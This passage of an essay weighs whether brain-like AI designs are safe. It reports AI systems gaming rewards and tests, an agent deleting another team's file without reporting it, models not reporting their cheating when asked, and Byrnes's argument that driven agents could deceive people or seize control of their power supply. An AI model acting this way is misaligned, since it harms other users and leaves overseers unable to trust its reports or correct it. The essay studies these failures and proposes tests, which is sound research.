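The better a model does under the standard setup, the less it gains from the extra memory. This may be because stronger models need less help, but the gain also had to shrink because scores with the extra memory were already close to 100%. Only a harder test could tell these explanations apart.

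To test a brain-like part, researchers would train small, medium and large models with and without it, giving both versions the same amount of computation at each size. If the part's advantage stayed the same or grew as the models got larger, they would have a good reason to build it into the largest systems. If the advantage disappeared, the larger models might be learning to do the part's job on their own. The theorem by Richens and colleagues gives some reason to expect this with world models, since an agent that can achieve enough goals that take many steps must have learned one, whether or not anyone designed it to.

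## Whether resemblance to the brain makes a design safe

An agent that learns faster than people could still harm them, so the claim that a brain-like design is safe needs its own evidence. Supporters hope that a machine with separate parts will be easier to understand and correct, and that built-in drives will keep it within limits.

### Parts that people can inspect

Rao and colleagues trace several faults of language models to the lack of a world model learned through action. They argue that models without one often learn flattery or reward hacking (getting the reward without doing the task) during reinforcement learning. An agent with their design would compare its predictions with what happens, which should help it reject implausible ideas, as a person knows that a cup won't float in midair.

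Separate parts could also make mistakes easier to diagnose. Suppose a household robot knocks over a vase. If its world model predicted that the vase would stay upright, the robot needs better predictions. If the model predicted the fall and the robot acted anyway, it has the wrong goal. When a single network does both jobs, these faults are harder to tell apart.

In the comments on his essay *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Byrnes also says he thinks it helps to know where the world model and the critic are and how each one learns, even if nobody can read the numbers inside them. A commenter replied that the labels could mislead, because the actor and critic probably learn partial world models of their own, and information about goals can leak into the main world model.

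Byrnes doubts that inspection will be enough. In his new version of *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he writes that people may never be able to describe some learned skills, such as how a charismatic salesperson wins over customers. If one entry in a world model takes careful study, millions could take far too long. The agent also keeps learning, so researchers would have to pause it repeatedly for new checks, and a less careful company could get ahead by letting its own agent run.

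Byrnes therefore thinks it doesn't matter whether a brain-like agent would be easier to read than a language model. This goes too far, since a design that cut the work of reading an agent by nine tenths would make frequent checks more practical. But nobody knows whether Rao and colleagues' design would do that, and they report no safety test.

### Costs that the agent can't change

LeCun's case for safety depends on the intrinsic cost, the part of his agent that measures discomfort. He wants designers to set it by hand and lock it so that the agent's behavior can't drift as it learns. For example, the cost would be high when the agent holds a dangerous tool and low when people nearby are happy or praise the agent.

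Suppose a kitchen robot has to carry a knife to the sink. A short route has a time penalty of 2 but passes a child, which adds a safety penalty of 100. A longer route has a time penalty of 5 and passes nobody. The robot compares 102 with 5 and takes the longer route. An attractive feature of planning is that the safety penalty applies to each plan before the robot acts. Training a policy to avoid children would only make the dangerous route less likely.

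The limit still depends on learned parts. The world model has to predict that the child will be in the way, and the cost module has to recognize a child and a knife. LeCun's 2022 paper describes the design without testing it.

### Copying other features of the brain

Mineault and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, list further ways that neuroscience might help. Most of them don't require an agent with a world model, an actor and a critic:

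- Build detailed models of the brain's sensory systems, work out what makes them reliable, and put that into AI.
- Train AI systems on recordings of brain activity, so that they represent the world more as people do.
- Infer the brain's own reward and learning objectives from behavior, neural networks and comparisons between species.

The sensory models are meant to improve robustness, or how well a system works on unfamiliar or altered inputs. Learning the brain's objectives is meant to help with specification, or giving a system the right goal. Training on brain recordings might help with both.

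Experiments give some support to the sensory route. In 2020, Joel Dapello and colleagues found that image-recognition networks coped better with altered images when their first stage was a fixed model of V1. This is evidence that copying part of the brain can make a system more dependable. But a robot that recognizes people more reliably won't necessarily treat them better, and the result isn't evidence about what an agent would want.

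### Byrnes's reply to LeCun

Byrnes shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how an intelligent machine will work, but thinks the drives LeCun suggests, such as hunger, pain and curiosity, could make such a machine dangerous. A robot that wants to avoid hunger wants a charged battery. If it realizes that people might not charge it, it has a reason to deceive them or to gain control of its own power supply. This is an example of what researchers call instrumental convergence, in which agents with very different goals all have reasons to stay running, gain resources and stop anyone from changing what they want.

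Byrnes argues that removing hunger and pain wouldn't solve the problem, because an agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and even a useful goal, such as designing a better solar cell, gives it similar reasons to seek control. He doesn't think every kind of goal must lead to this. It becomes likely when a capable agent cares about how the world will be weeks or years from now, because the agent then has time to use the power it gains.

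LeCun also wants social drives, such as pleasure in other people's joy. His paper describes them in a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how an engineer might build them:

1. Record video from the robot's cameras.
2. Ask people to score each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as "Are nearby humans experiencing joy?" and "Is a human in pain right now?"
3. Combine the scores, counting pain as negative.
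4. Train a network to predict the combined score for any frame, then freeze it and add it to the intrinsic cost.

A robot with this drive could score very well by strapping people to beds and constantly supplying them with heroin, because they would be close by, free of pain, and grateful. Byrnes doesn't claim that the robot would do exactly this, but he sees no strong reason to expect that it wouldn't do something similar.

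#### A fixed module that reads a changing code

One commenter objected that LeCun's cost module would receive the world model's summary of a scene, not raw video. LeCun's paper does describe the module this way, and this design might help, since a summary could represent that the people in the scene are prisoners. Byrnes answered that humans would then have to label summaries they can't read.

He also pointed out that the summaries change as the agent learns, while the cost module is supposed to stay fixed. Suppose one number in the summary stands for "a person is smiling" when engineers lock the module. After more learning, the same number might stand for "a person's mouth is open", and the module would reward screams. Engineers could freeze the part of the network that produces the summaries, but then the agent couldn't learn new ways to describe the world.

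Roman Leventov's *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) proposes changes to LeCun's design that might meet these objections. In the comments on Byrnes's essay, Leventov suggested training extra networks to translate the agent's internal states into text and slowing the world model's learning enough for its safety systems and the public to keep up. He thought the model's highest levels might have to stay nearly the same for five years at a time. This could work in principle, but it gives up much of the quick, continual learning that makes the brain attractive to copy.

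#### People as evidence

Byrnes often argues that a safe brain-like machine is possible because people have the original version of the design and many of them are kind, but he considers this argument weak. Kindness might depend on growing up in a human body, among other people and at human speed, conditions that engineers could hardly reproduce.

Some people lack sympathy, which is a further reason to doubt that resembling the brain makes a design safe. Byrnes notes that sociopaths also feel hunger, pain and curiosity, and that treating them well doesn't make them care about others. He therefore thinks kindness depends on specific drives. In rodents, researchers have found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that control parenting and sociability, and others that control aggression. Byrnes expects the same in people, but nobody understands the human drives well enough to write them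 as code.

This is the most serious problem for the argument that resembling the brain makes a design safe. Proposals for brain-like AI mostly copy the cortex, the striatum and the dopamine signal. If Byrnes is right about where kindness comes from, an engineer could copy all three accurately and leave out the part that makes people care about one another. Copying that part too might not be enough, since people have it and still harm one another.

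### Exploiting a learned world model

An actor that trains in imagination can learn to exploit errors in its world model. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom experiment is the classic example. The player had to dodge fireballs, and its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to a maximum of 2,100. An average score of 750 counted as solving the game.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained controllers inside imagined games with different amounts of randomness, then tested them in the real one:

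| Randomness setting | Average score in the imagined game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controllers with nearly perfect scores in the imagined game did slightly worse in the real game than a controller that moved at random, which scored 210. At the lowest setting, the imagined monsters never fired, whatever the player did, so the controller had nothing to learn. The researchers also saw a controller move in ways that made fireballs vanish as they formed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) says that an agent trained this way "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network".

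More randomness helped because a trick that depends on an exact response from the model stops working when the response varies. Too much randomness made the imagined game so hard that the controller learned less. Results varied widely from game to game, so the order of the top three settings matters less than their large advantage over the bottom two.

Ha and Schmidhuber could find the best setting by testing each controller in the real game, where failure did no harm. Engineers couldn't safely do the same with a robot surgeon. Agents such as DreamerV3 have another remedy. They keep collecting real experience, which can correct the world model where the actor has found a flaw. Dreamer 4 can't do this, but its penalty for straying from human play should keep it closer to situations its world model was trained on.

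Byrnes sees some promise in making an agent prefer familiar situations, but he warns that the obvious ways of doing this would also stop the agent from learning new things or making discoveries, which is what people want a general intelligence for.

### Exploiting a learned reward

An accurate world model doesn't help if the reward is wrong. In Dargazany's GAN proposal, the discriminator supplies the reward by measuring how much closer each step brings the agent to a target.

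Suppose a baking robot's target is a photograph of a perfect loaf. In its training pictures, finished loaves are brown and raw dough is pale, so the discriminator learns to measure distance from the target by color. It assigns raw dough a distance of 10 and a typical baked loaf a distance of 1. Baking the dough therefore gives a reward of 10 − 1 = 9. Painting the dough an ideal shade of brown reduces the distance to 0 and gives a reward of 10.

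The robot would learn to paint. Its world model could correctly predict the effect of every brushstroke, and its critic could correctly predict the reward. The critic's TD errors would shrink to zero, as they should after successful learning. Even if those errors perfectly matched the activity of dopamine neurons, the match wouldn't reveal the problem.

The discriminator in the GAN proposal keeps learning, which is an advantage over a frozen reward like the one Byrnes imagined. Once trained on enough pictures of painted dough, it can learn that flat brown objects aren't loaves, and the robot will have to find something better. But the discriminator can only evaluate what is in the picture, so no amount of training on photographs will expose a loaf with a perfect crust and a raw middle. The designers would have to notice the problem and add a new measurement, such as the temperature inside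 the loaf. Dargazany never tested the learned reward, so it is unclear how often such failures would happen.

### Why better planning can make this worse

An actor can also exploit the critic's mistakes, even if the reward is right. Suppose the critic judges most plans well but greatly overrates one strange plan in every thousand. An agent that considers 10 plans has about a 1% chance of finding an overrated one. With the same critic, an agent that considers 10,000 plans is almost certain to find one, and it will choose that plan because it has the highest score.

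Byrnes argues that this will be a serious problem for agents that can invent new technology, because many of their possible actions will be unlike anything the critic has learned from. To the agent, a plan that exploits an error in the critic looks just like a brilliant idea. Leventov answers that people have the same problem, and suggests relying more on scientific models than on intuition when judging plans. That might catch some errors, but if people make them too, copying the brain wouldn't remove them.

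### Cheating by models with the same broad recipe

The behavior of today's leading language models can show whether the general combination of generative training and reinforcement learning is enough to make a system safe. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

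| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, so the broad recipe doesn't determine how a model behaves. Models from the same company also differ greatly. The figures are uncertain (the range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), but not by enough to explain the gap between the highest and lowest rates.

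The table doesn't show what caused the differences, because the models vary in size, data, training and ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a narrower range in July 2026, when five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats such figures as minimums, since the automated monitor can miss cases. According to the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi (2026), AISI thinks cheating depends largely on training methods, including those meant to make models behave well, and not just on ability. It also warns that cheating doesn't show that a model intends to deceive as a person might.

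These results count against part of Rao and colleagues' explanation of reward hacking. If reward hacking came mainly from the lack of a separate, grounded world model, language models without one should all do it often, but GPT-6.2 Astra rarely did in Gray Swan's scenarios. A separate world model might reduce cheating further, but it doesn't seem necessary for a low rate on this test.

Byrnes would not expect a low rate of cheating to carry over to a brain-like agent. He argues that language models get most of their abilities by imitating human text, which also teaches them to follow instructions sensibly. A brain-like agent would learn mainly from reward and its own experience, so it wouldn't get this benefit. If he is right, making AI more like the brain could make it less safe than today's models. His argument is harder to assess now that reinforcement learning plays a large part in training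 language models, yet the best of them still seldom cheat in Gray Swan's test.

### What evidence would support a safety claim

#### Good behavior when conditions change

A low rate of cheating in one setting may not hold in another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and the rate reached 94% when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

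The cheating also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again when the record was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had seen only an empty record. Testing one agent alone would not reveal these effects.

Clear instructions against cheating can reduce it, but not in every model. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, lowered the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more when instructed not to. Some cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's computer systems, so a monitor that watched only web searches would have made the instructions look more effective than they were.

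Researchers should therefore test a brain-like agent alone and in groups, with and without supervision, and with rewards that contain deliberate loopholes. Because such an agent would keep learning, they should also repeat the tests after months of use. Even if an agent never cheats in 300 independent runs, its true rate of cheating could still be as high as about 1%, which would be far too high for an action that could kill someone.

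#### Interpretability tests that could fail

The claim that the design is interpretable needs to be tested, because a convincing account of an agent's parts isn't enough to establish it. Researchers could train 20 agents, give half of them a hidden loophole in their reward, and ask a separate team to use only the agents' internal activity to identify which ones have it. The team would also have to predict what each agent would do in a situation new to it. If the team did no better than chance, the claim would fail.

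The team should then change the part it believes is responsible and see whether the behavior changes as predicted, because a network can contain information it doesn't use, as Rodrigues and Kang's experiments on HRM suggest. Asking the agent is no substitute for this test, since CyberScoop quotes AISI's finding that models "did not reliably report this behavior when asked" and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning.

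The team's results would support Rao and colleagues only if the team did better with an agent that keeps its world model and policies separate than with one that mixes them.

#### Comparison with equally capable designs

An agent that can't find a loophole will look honest. A fair test of whether brain-like design reduces cheating would compare a brain-like agent with an ordinary one of equal ability, trained on the same tasks with the same reward and safety training. Otherwise, a difference in cheating could come from weaker skills or more careful training.

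The comparison would also need about 550 independent runs of each design to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between cheating rates of 4% and 8%. Repeating a few scenarios many times wouldn't be enough, because an agent that finds a loophole once may find it every time.

If the brain-like agents cheated less across many kinds of task, researchers could remove their brain-like features one at a time to find out which ones helped. They might find that a fixed cost module reduced cheating while the separate world model had no effect, or that a penalty no neuroscientist had suggested accounted for the whole difference.
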